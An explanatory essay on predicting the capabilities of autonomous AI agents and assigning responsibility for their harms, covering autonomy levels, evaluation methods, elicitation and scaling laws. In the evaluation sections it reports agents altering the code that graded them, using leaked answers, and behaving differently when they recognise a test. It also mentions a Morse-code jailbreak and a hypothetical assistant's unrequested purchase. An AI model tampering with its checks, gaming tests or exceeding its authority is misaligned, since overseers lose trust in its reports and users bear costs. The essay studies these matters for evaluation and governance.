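# Predicting the Capabilities of Highly Autonomous AI Systems and Assigning Responsibility for Them

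## What is being predicted, and what responsibility means

A highly autonomous AI system pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own means with little or no human direction. Companies use such systems to write software, do research, answer customers and make purchases. Developers often cannot predict what a new system will be able to do, and when a system causes harm, it can be unclear who is responsible. Researchers study these two problems mostly in separate literatures. Computer scientists try to predict the systems' capabilities and behavior, while philosophers and lawyers ask how to divide responsibility among the people and firms that fund, build, deploy and use the systems.

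### Autonomy

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical AI assistant that is asked to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant has a web browser, a stored payment card and permission to spend without asking first. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. No one had told it to buy a ticket or specified the steps it should take. The assistant is an *agent* in the usual current sense because it has a goal set by someone else, tools for acting on the world, and freedom to choose how to pursue that goal.

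Autonomy comes in degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. At the bottom, a system can act only as the person directing it dictates. In the middle, it does most tasks alone but needs that person's input for critical decisions. At "high autonomy", it does everything by itself in certain circumstances and has human oversight in others. At "full autonomy", it has no human oversight. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, most agents fall short of the top of the scale.

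*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, not an automatic result of its skill. It grades agents by how much their designers leave for the user to do. To illustrate the grades, it keeps the agent's model and tools the same and uses a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. A user who is the agent's operator plans the work while the agent suggests search queries. A collaborator splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant comments on the agent's plan but cannot take over the work. An approver hears from the agent only at critical points, and an observer only watches. If the company running the cheesecake assistant had made its users approvers of large purchases, the same assistant would have had to show them the ticket before paying for it.

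The range of actions open to an agent is separate from how closely anyone supervises it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, calls this range the "action-space" and treats autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide when and how to act. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may run all day in the background without supervision, which makes it highly autonomous, but it can still do very little. An agent's skill does not determine either its action-space or its autonomy. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an assessment of what an agent is able to do informs, but does not determine, the level of autonomy an organisation allows it.

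### Models and systems

The *model* is the trained network at the core of an agent, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input into an output. The *system* is the model together with its instructions, tools, memory, permissions and computing budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

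Predicting what a system can do therefore takes more than a forecast about its model, and forecasters can't simply add a fixed bonus for each tool, because a tool's benefit depends on the model using it. When Anthropic had its model Claude Fable 5 play the card game Slay the Spire, access to files for keeping notes improved its play three times as much as it improved that of another Claude model, Opus 4.8. A tool can also become unnecessary. Earlier Claude models needed an elaborate helper program to play Pokémon, but Fable 5 finished the game from raw screenshots.

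A model learns its abilities through training; developers don't program them line by line. Development begins with pre-training, in which the network makes predictions about an enormous body of data and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, starting with random predictions. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but isn't tailored to any particular use.

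In post-training, which comes next, developers train the base model further on selected examples. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the others. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a check that the answer is correct. Much of the recent progress has come from training models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and from letting them use more computation on those steps. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (2023, with later updates) describes how developers can also train models to use tools such as browsers and calculators.

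The developer chooses the data and the rewards, and tests the network to find out what it has learned from them. The tests do not catch everything. One released system consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites this as a problem discovered only after release. Presumably the system's developers had trained it to refuse the same request in plain English, but had not thought of Morse code or had not known that the model could read it well enough to answer.

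### Capability and propensity

A *capability* is what a system can do when someone sets it up and directs it to do it. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin define the term more precisely in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). As *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises their account, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". This definition excludes flukes but includes abilities that the model has never displayed, perhaps because nobody asked for them or because its training led it to refuse. Testers therefore infer a capability from a pattern of behaviour, since a single result may reflect only luck or poor instructions.

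A *propensity* is what a system tends to do when it is free to choose. The cheesecake assistant is capable of buying things online, and it used the same capability to buy the plane ticket that it would have used to buy cream cheese. Whether it tends to check with its user before spending a large sum is a matter of propensity, and an assistant that is better at shopping does not necessarily check more often. Buying this ticket on this day was a single act, and even someone who knew both the capability and the propensity could only have estimated how likely it was.

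Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show that the two ideas call for different mathematics. For capability they take a standard model from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the odds turn as ability passes difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is one half, and more ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little. So they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

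P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band in which the system does well, and A scales the peak to 1. One of the test questions offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average), and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A very cautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, though either may be able to calculate these averages.

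Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families towards either extreme on four propensities, including risk aversion. The propensities they estimated from one set of questions predicted behaviour on held-back tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. This is decent evidence that a forecast needs both. However, they wrote easy questions so that lack of ability would not obscure the propensities, because other factors often dominate on typical benchmarks. It is less clear how much propensity adds to a forecast for long and difficult work.

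### The parties

The *developer* of the cheesecake assistant trained its model, or substantially modified one that somebody else had trained. The *deployer* put the assistant to work and set its tools, permissions and supervision. The *user* gave it the task. Shavit and colleagues use roughly these three roles. We can add a fourth, the *sponsor*, which funds or commissions a system and may be an investor, a government or a corporate client. Sponsors are involved because building a leading system from scratch is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the UK government observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought funding and partnerships with cloud companies largely to pay for more computing power.

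One company may fill several of these roles. In another example from Shavit and colleagues, OpenAI trains GPT-4 and runs the service through which other firms reach it, an application company builds a scheduling assistant on that service, and a customer asks the assistant to arrange a meeting. OpenAI is the developer and shares the role of deployer with the application company. If the application company trains the model further on its own data, it may also take on part of the developer's role. A firm that finances, trains and runs an agent for its own staff fills all four roles. Feng and colleagues also count an agent as a user when it calls on a second agent, which adds a step between any human and the eventual act.

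Any of these parties might have prevented the trip to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have withheld purchasing authority. Even the airline could have required a human to confirm the booking. Shavit and colleagues conclude that each party can arguably blame the others.

### Senses of responsibility

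Part of the awkwardness is that "responsible" has several senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four, using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means being a cause of something, though not necessarily the main one. The user's request, the deployer's decision to allow unapproved spending and the model's output all helped cause the purchase. Role-responsibility is the tasks and duties that come with a position, and it exists before anything has gone wrong. For example, an engineer at the deployer might be responsible for setting a spending limit. Legal liability is exposure to a legal sanction, such as a court order for the deployer to repay the fare because it breached a duty of care to its customer. An engineer has moral responsibility if she freely switched off the spending limit when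 she could have foreseen what might follow. She is then an author of the outcome and owes an explanation for it. Porter and colleagues treat blame as a further step, and on their account she deserves it if she also fell short of the care she owed to other people.

In their scheme, liability and moral responsibility both require being a cause, but being a cause is not enough for either. Liability also requires a legal duty, and blame requires a moral duty or a general standard of care. Tracing every cause of the ticket is therefore not enough to show that anyone should pay for it.

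The assistant itself was a cause and had a task, but Porter and colleagues assign it no further responsibility. No legal system recognises AI systems as persons, and in their view such a system is not a moral agent because it cannot choose not to act as it does. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion on the grounds that AI systems lack consciousness or understanding. This is the dominant view, though it is closer to a working assumption than to a proof. It implies that any further responsibility lies with the people and institutions around the machine.

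For those people, Porter and colleagues say that moral responsibility requires two conditions besides causation, both from a tradition that begins with Aristotle. The control condition requires that a party could in practice have chosen not to bring the outcome about. The knowledge condition requires that the party did not act in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The law has its own tests of foreseeability. Who can be held responsible for a system therefore depends partly on what can be predicted about it.

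The knowledge condition covers what a party could reasonably have found out, as well as what it knew. A deployer who never tested the assistant with a payment card has a poor excuse if an afternoon of testing would have shown it buying plane tickets. The excuse is much better if no test available at the time would have shown this. If every party has such an excuse, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions for responsibility. What a party could have found out also depends on its access to the system. The developer can test the model at length but may never see the tools that a deployer later connects to it, while the user usually sees only the finished product.

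*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the more autonomous a system is, the more control people give up. This makes it harder to tell who is in control. No one was controlling the cheesecake assistant when it paid for the ticket, but someone had earlier decided to let it pay without asking, and that person had full control over the decision. How much they are to blame for it depends largely on what they could have expected the assistant to do.

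## Measuring what a system can do, and what a test misses

The most direct way to find out what a system can do is to give it tasks and count how many it completes. Evaluators usually do this with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and deployers use them to decide what work to give it. But a score applies only to the system, tasks and conditions tested. The same model may do much better or much worse with other tools, more time or slightly different tasks.

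### The steps of an evaluation

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has published guidelines and an example protocol for these tests (METR 2024). An evaluator begins by naming a capability specific enough to check, such as "can break into an unpatched web server without help" rather than "good at hacking."

The evaluator then sets the system's tools, its instructions, the number of attempts, and the amount of text it may read and write, counted in tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). METR wants the computing budget for each task to be at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it. The published result should include these choices. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, a capability claim that omits them is only a claim about a testing configuration.

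The tasks have to require the named capability itself. A quiz on hacking terms would be a poor test of hacking ability, because a model could answer every question correctly and still be unable to break into anything. In a 2025 call for better evaluations, the funder Open Philanthropy preferred tasks that mirror the work of human professionals and include the hardest steps toward the harm in question.

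The next step is *elicitation*, which means getting the system to perform as well as it can. The evaluator rewrites the prompts, adds tools, fixes the software around the model and may train the model further. The evaluator does this on separate practice tasks, because tuning a system on the test itself would make it better at that test and perhaps at nothing else. The evaluator can stop when another team could no longer improve the score quickly and predictably. METR wants the final score to reflect improvements that people could plausibly make after release, partly because someone who misuses a model may modify it first.

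The evaluator runs the test tasks only after that, several times each, because the same agent can complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. A program, a person or another model scores the runs. Someone should also read the records of the failed runs to see whether the agent or the test caused the failure. METR then combines the results into one figure, the length of task the system can handle. It expects the whole evaluation to take a small team about a month and cost a few million dollars.

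### What success and failure prove

A success on a test sets a lower bound on a system's ability. If an agent breaks into a test server, it can break into that server, and more time or better tools might let it do more but can't undo the result. The success has to come from the ability being tested, which it doesn't if the agent found the password in a blog post about the benchmark. One success in many attempts shows only that success is possible, whereas a capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense requires reliable success.

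A failure is harder to interpret than a success. The system may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of tokens, been given a broken tool, misread an ambiguous instruction, refused the task or had bad luck. An evaluator who wants to say that the system *cannot* break into the server has to rule out the other explanations, and even then someone may later find a better prompt. How strongly a failure supports an upper bound on the system's ability depends on how hard the evaluator tried to get a success.

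The difficulty of the tasks also affects what a test can show. A system that can't fix a simple bug almost certainly can't write a new kind of computer worm, so failing an easy task can rule out a danger. Passing one doesn't show whether the system could write the worm. Open Philanthropy asked for tests hard enough that a high score would be compelling evidence that the system could cause serious harm.

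### Fifty clean runs

Suppose an evaluator sets the break-in task 50 times and the agent fails every time. If its true chance of success on each run is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. By the usual convention, the evaluator keeps every value of p that would produce such a result at least 5% of the time. The largest of these solves

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058. At 95% confidence, then, 50 clean runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5.8%.

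| True success rate | Chance of no success in 50 runs | Expected successes in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 100 |
| 1% | 61% | 1,000 |
| 5.8% | 5% | 5,800 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 10,000 |

This test would miss an ability that works one time in a hundred more often than not, yet that ability would still succeed about 1,000 times in 100,000 uses. The same arithmetic applies to unwanted behaviour. A deployer who sees a shopping assistant fill 50 orders without an unrequested purchase cannot, on that evidence alone, rule out 5,800 unrequested purchases in the next 100,000 orders.

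As a rule of thumb, n clean runs give a bound of about 3/n. A bound of one in 100,000 would take roughly 300,000 clean runs, which few evaluators could complete with an agent that works for hours on each task. METR suggests that anyone who has promised to take precautions above some threshold should keep repeating the tasks until the whole 95% interval lies below it, with a statistical correction for stopping as soon as the result looks good. Otherwise, they should treat the model as if it were above the threshold.

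The bound holds only if later uses resemble the tested ones, however many runs there are. Fifty runs against one server are weak evidence about a different server. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents act as an airline's customer service staff. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in on tasks where the simulated customer kept pressing for an exception to the airline's rules. The two models would therefore differ much more than their scores suggest at an airline with pushier customers than the benchmark's. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are taking a test.

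### Peak and consistent performance

Sometimes a very small change to a task is enough to change whether a system gets it right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three close variants with different names, layout or details.

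In one family of four variants of a spatial reasoning task, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The 18 models got it wrong in 78 of 108 runs (72%), compared with 11 of 324 runs (about 3%) on the other three variants combined. Kelly and colleagues had checked by hand that the logic of the task was the same in each variant. A tester who used only the other three would have estimated a failure rate of about 3%.

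Each model answered every question six times, and the answers were scored in several ways. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. With four tries at each of the four questions in a family, they always got at least one of the sixteen answers right. When all sixteen had to be right, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 86%.

The strict score is unforgiving by design. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those six answers, picked at random, are all correct is

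C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. One slip in six gives 5/15, so a single mistake cuts the model's score on that question to a third. The scores of the four questions are then multiplied together.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and got all sixteen tries at a question right 92.4% of the time. If its mistakes fell at random, the second figure would be only about 70%. It is higher because the model tends to get the same few questions wrong every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model always missed and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Evaluators can find the occasional failures by repeating a test, but they need more varied questions to find the consistent ones.

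Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on their panel had failed. The set is therefore much harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, and the best models' score of 86% does not mean that they mishandle one easy job in seven. Individual human testers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but they tended to fail on different kinds of questions than the models did. In the wider pool of candidate questions, people did best on the visual ones, whereas visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. A deployer who expects the system to make the same mistakes as a careful person will therefore check for the wrong ones.

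At the other extreme, an evaluator can measure the best result anyone could get with repeated attempts. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times on each question. The best single model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average. A perfect selector that sent each question to the model most likely to get it right would have scored 88.8%, after correcting for the luck in picking the highest of many noisy scores. A free and infallible judge that picked a correct answer from all the models' attempts, whenever there was one, would have scored 95.2%.

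The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", is easy to misread. The 82% is the average, over the 16 benchmarks, of the percentage by which the infallible judge would cut the best single model's errors. The average error would fall from 17.6% to 4.8%, a cut of 73%. No single model performs this well, and on some benchmarks chance contributes to the result. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions, and random guessing would probably produce the right answer at least once in 210 attempts at a question. On Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, the judge would raise the score from 40.8% to 74.2%, but the average cost of a task would rise from $2.61 to $122.89.

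A system's best performance is still the right thing to measure for some purposes. An attacker trying to break into a server can make two hundred attempts, and a successful login is nearly perfect evidence of which one worked. A customer who asks an assistant to buy cream cheese gets one attempt, and no one checks it before the money is spent. Tests for dangerous capabilities should therefore measure the best result of many tries, while tests of fitness for ordinary work should measure how often the system fails.

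### Weak elicitation

Extra attempts are only one way to get more out of a trained model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed the others known at the time, including tools, better prompts, software that lets a model divide a task among copies of itself, methods of choosing among several answers, and further training on better data. To compare gains on different benchmarks, they converted each gain into training compute. If a model trained with compute C does as well with an enhancement as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the *compute-equivalent gain* is C′/C.

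Toolformer, a small model, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on benchmarks of facts, mathematics and dates. Its gain on those benchmarks, measured in training compute, was therefore more than 20, and the extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Most of the enhancements in the review had gains above 5, and the extra training typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also could not say whether the gains would grow or shrink with larger models.

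Newer work has tested how much the set-up affects agents' scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation. An evaluator who used only light elicitation would have missed nearly half of what the model could do on that benchmark.

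The most systematic evidence comes from a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). Six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were given much larger token budgets than usual. The models could summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and submit up to 999 answers to each task. A task counted as solved if any answer was right, so these are also peak scores.

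The effect depended heavily on the benchmark. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the token budget from the usual 1 million to 10 million raised the average score by 11.7 percentage points. The gain was 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. It was only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, another software benchmark, probably in part because evaluators already use a large budget for it. The FrontierMath gain was measured on only twelve problems and varied widely between models, so its exact size is unreliable.

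Repeated submission added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right, but 9.3 points when they did not. Much of a model's measured ability on that benchmark thus depends on whether it gets outside feedback about its mistakes.

They also found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. This partly answers the question that Davidson and colleagues left open. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore underestimate the newest model more than it does older ones, making progress look slower than it is.

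An evaluator can often spot weak elicitation in the results. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, the token budget is limiting it. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models in the institute's tests were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are only lower bounds. Another sign is a large number of failures unrelated to the task's difficulty. According to Kirgis and colleagues, errors in using tools account for half or more of the failures in some evaluations, and supplying a missing tool often improves performance by over 10%.

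### Broken tasks and leaked answers

Sometimes the test is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, looking first for tasks that almost every agent failed and that better agents failed more often than worse ones. If a task is just hard, better agents should fail it less often. They found faults in 25 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy; eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Across 13 agents, the average rate of succeeding on a task five times in a row was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 without faults.

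Some of that rise was inevitable, because they searched for tasks that agents failed. A similar search for tasks that agents passed too easily might have lowered the score again. But they checked the faults by hand, and an agent isn't at fault for disagreeing with an answer key that breaks the rules the agent was told to follow. Anyone who relied on the original score would have thought these agents were about half as dependable as they were.

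Faulty grading can also make a system look more capable than it is. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass the SWE-bench tests. Passing shows that the code works on the cases the tests cover, but maintainers have other requirements too.

Leaked test items also raise scores. When questions or close copies of them end up in a model's training data, the model can recall an answer instead of working it out, a problem known as *contamination*. Agents with tools can also find answers during the test. In the cases that Kirgis and colleagues collected, agents came across solutions to hacking exercises on blogs and opened the benchmark's own data online. Agents also used a software project's version history to read a later version in which the bug had already been fixed, and some altered the code that graded them.

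Contamination may show up as higher scores on old, public questions than on new or secret ones of the same difficulty. This is why Open Philanthropy asked grant applicants to hold some questions back and measure the difference. Kelly and colleagues released only 112 of their 544 questions. For an agent that looks things up, the surest check is to read the record of what it did. A success that relied on a leaked answer is not evidence of the ability under test, so the evaluator should not count it towards a lower bound.

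### When every model scores well

A benchmark can be free of faults and leaks and still stop being useful, because the best models all come close to the highest score anyone gets. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark *saturated* when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are near that ceiling. They measure this by comparing the gap between the best model's score s₁ and the fifth-best model's score s₅ with the statistical uncertainty in that gap, SE:

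S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty and close to 0 when it is large. Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 29 had an S of 0.7 or more, which they class as high. Older benchmarks tended to have higher values. Benchmarks with secret questions did not have clearly lower values, but only four of the 60 had such questions, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

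The count of 29 depends on how uncertainty is calculated. Ordinarily, uncertainty falls as a test gets more questions. Akhtar and colleagues weakened this effect by using the square root of the number of questions, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate. If the best model scores 96% and the fifth-best 95% on a benchmark with 10,000 questions, their formula gives an S of 0.89, which makes the benchmark saturated. The ordinary formula gives an S of almost zero, because 10,000 questions are enough to establish a one-point difference. When they applied the ordinary formula to all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same band. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but the number of saturated benchmarks is much less certain.

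When a test is saturated, its scores hide differences between systems that may matter a great deal in use. Requiring consistently correct answers is one way to reveal them. In Humanity's First Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all sixteen answers had to be right, although a few of those points reflect Claude's refusals to answer.

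Another way to measure capability is to look at how models reached their correct answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this with past data. For each half-year, it treats the questions that the previous half-year's three best models all answered correctly as a saturated benchmark. The goal is to predict how well new models would do on the remaining, harder questions, using only transcripts of the new models' correct answers to the easy ones. The most successful method had a language model compare transcripts from two models at a time and judge which model seemed more capable.

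For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error of these predictions was 0.26, against 1.37 for a forecast based on the saturated scores alone, which the paper reports as a 5.3-fold improvement. The comparison is a little generous because that forecast gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. A forecast that assumed some progress would have been harder to beat. The improvement was clear only in coding and hacking, and was too small to distinguish from chance in science and mathematics.

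The method failed badly on models trained to reason at length before answering. The test for early 2025 was the first to include such models, and the judge could compare them only with models from the previous half-year. It put their mathematical ability 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. On the S-shaped curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues borrowed from educational testing, with a slope of 1, a model forecast to have an even chance of solving a problem would really have solved it 89% to 95% of the time. Hiding the long reasoning from the judge removed only about half the error.

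## Predicting the abilities of a model that has not been trained yet

A developer has to decide whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run before there is a model to test. The usual way to forecast the model's abilities is to train a series of small models by the same recipe, measure how they improve as they grow, and extend the curve to the size of the planned model. Developers first use training compute to predict the model's error in predicting text, then use that error to predict its score on a task people care about.

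### From compute to error

Developers measure the error as *pre-training loss*, also known as log-perplexity. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." The evaluator shows the model the first three words, finds the probability it gives to "chocolate" as the next token, and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of these values over every token of a text that the model did not see in training. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

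A *scaling law* is a fitted equation that relates this loss to the model's size, its data and its training compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because text is partly unpredictable. No reader could be certain, for example, that the sentence would end in "chocolate". A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. They estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

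Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between a larger model and more data. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. The equation gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs only slightly more compute, and its loss by the same equation is 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. Hoffmann and colleagues trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

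If the developer makes the best division at every budget, the law needs only one variable, the compute C:

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

Here L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and the developer estimates a and b from the small runs. The loss falls very regularly as compute grows, but slowly, because the exponent b is small. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%.

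Loss can be forecast well because pre-training directly reduces it. It is averaged over a huge number of predictions, so it has little noise, and it changes with even a tiny improvement in the probability of the right token. Every small run therefore adds information about the curve.

The fitted numbers are less certain than the form of the equation. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the Chinchilla data in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got a data exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28. The fit also holds only for one training recipe, and some improvements to the recipe work much better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A developer who tested that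 design only in small runs might drop it.

### From error to task score

A deployer wants to know whether a model can fix bugs, and a loss of 1.94 does not answer that. The forecaster needs another equation to turn the loss into a score. A common choice is an S-shaped curve like the one Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used for capability:

score = c + (m − c) · σ(k(L₀ − L))

Here, c is the score from pure guessing, and m is the highest score any model can get. L₀ is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between c and m, and k sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

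The difficulty is estimating L₀. If every small model scores no better than guessing, all the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and any value of L₀ well below the losses seen so far fits them equally well. The small runs show that the rise hasn't started, but they contain almost no information about when it will.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's developers made both parts of the forecast work for one benchmark, ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. They used training runs of up to 10^22 operations to predict how much probability their largest model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, would put on the right answers. They then converted this into a percentage of correct answers, and the forecast was only slightly too low. But they fitted the curve relating probability to accuracy partly to their older Llama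 2 models, whose results already covered a good part of it. A developer forecasting an ability that no model has yet shown has no comparable results to fit a curve to.

Accurately predicting scores on one benchmark also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions on the next. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results and found that task scores followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time. Small changes to the experimental set-up sometimes changed the trend completely.

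### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known public record of such a forecast. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It did this by fitting the one-variable law above to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very accurate.

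It also tried to predict a useful skill. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, each graded by running the model's code. A model's *pass rate* on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

−mean[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

with its own fitted values of α and k. The logarithm matters here. A pass rate that goes from 0.1% to 1% looks like nothing on an ordinary chart, but on a logarithmic scale it is as large a step as going from 10% to 100%.

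OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its forecasts were good for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The report presents the omission as part of the method. OpenAI presumably left those 15 problems out because the small models solved them too rarely for anyone to estimate a pass rate. Unfortunately, a new ability would first appear on problems of that kind.

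Extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction for another task, Hindsight Neglect. In this task, the model reads about a bet and its outcome, then judges whether the person was right to take the bet. Taking a bet with terrible odds is a bad decision even if the person happens to win. Larger models had been getting worse at these questions, apparently because the outcome influenced their answers more, but GPT-4 answered them almost perfectly. The report also gives GPT-4's scores on the bar exam and many other human exams, but it includes no forecasts of those scores made beforehand.

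### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) had already collected many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. For example, GPT-3 models with up to several billion weights could hardly do three-digit addition, while the version with 13 billion weights did much better. On MMLU, a broad exam, models with around 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

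If this is how abilities generally arrive, a developer can't know what it is building until it has built it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Take a task whose answer is 20 tokens long, and count the answer as right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

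P(whole answer right) = p^20

| Accuracy per token | Average tokens right, out of 20 | Answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

When a model's per-token accuracy rises from 80% to 99%, the middle column shows modest, steady progress, while the last column shows a change from useless to fairly dependable.

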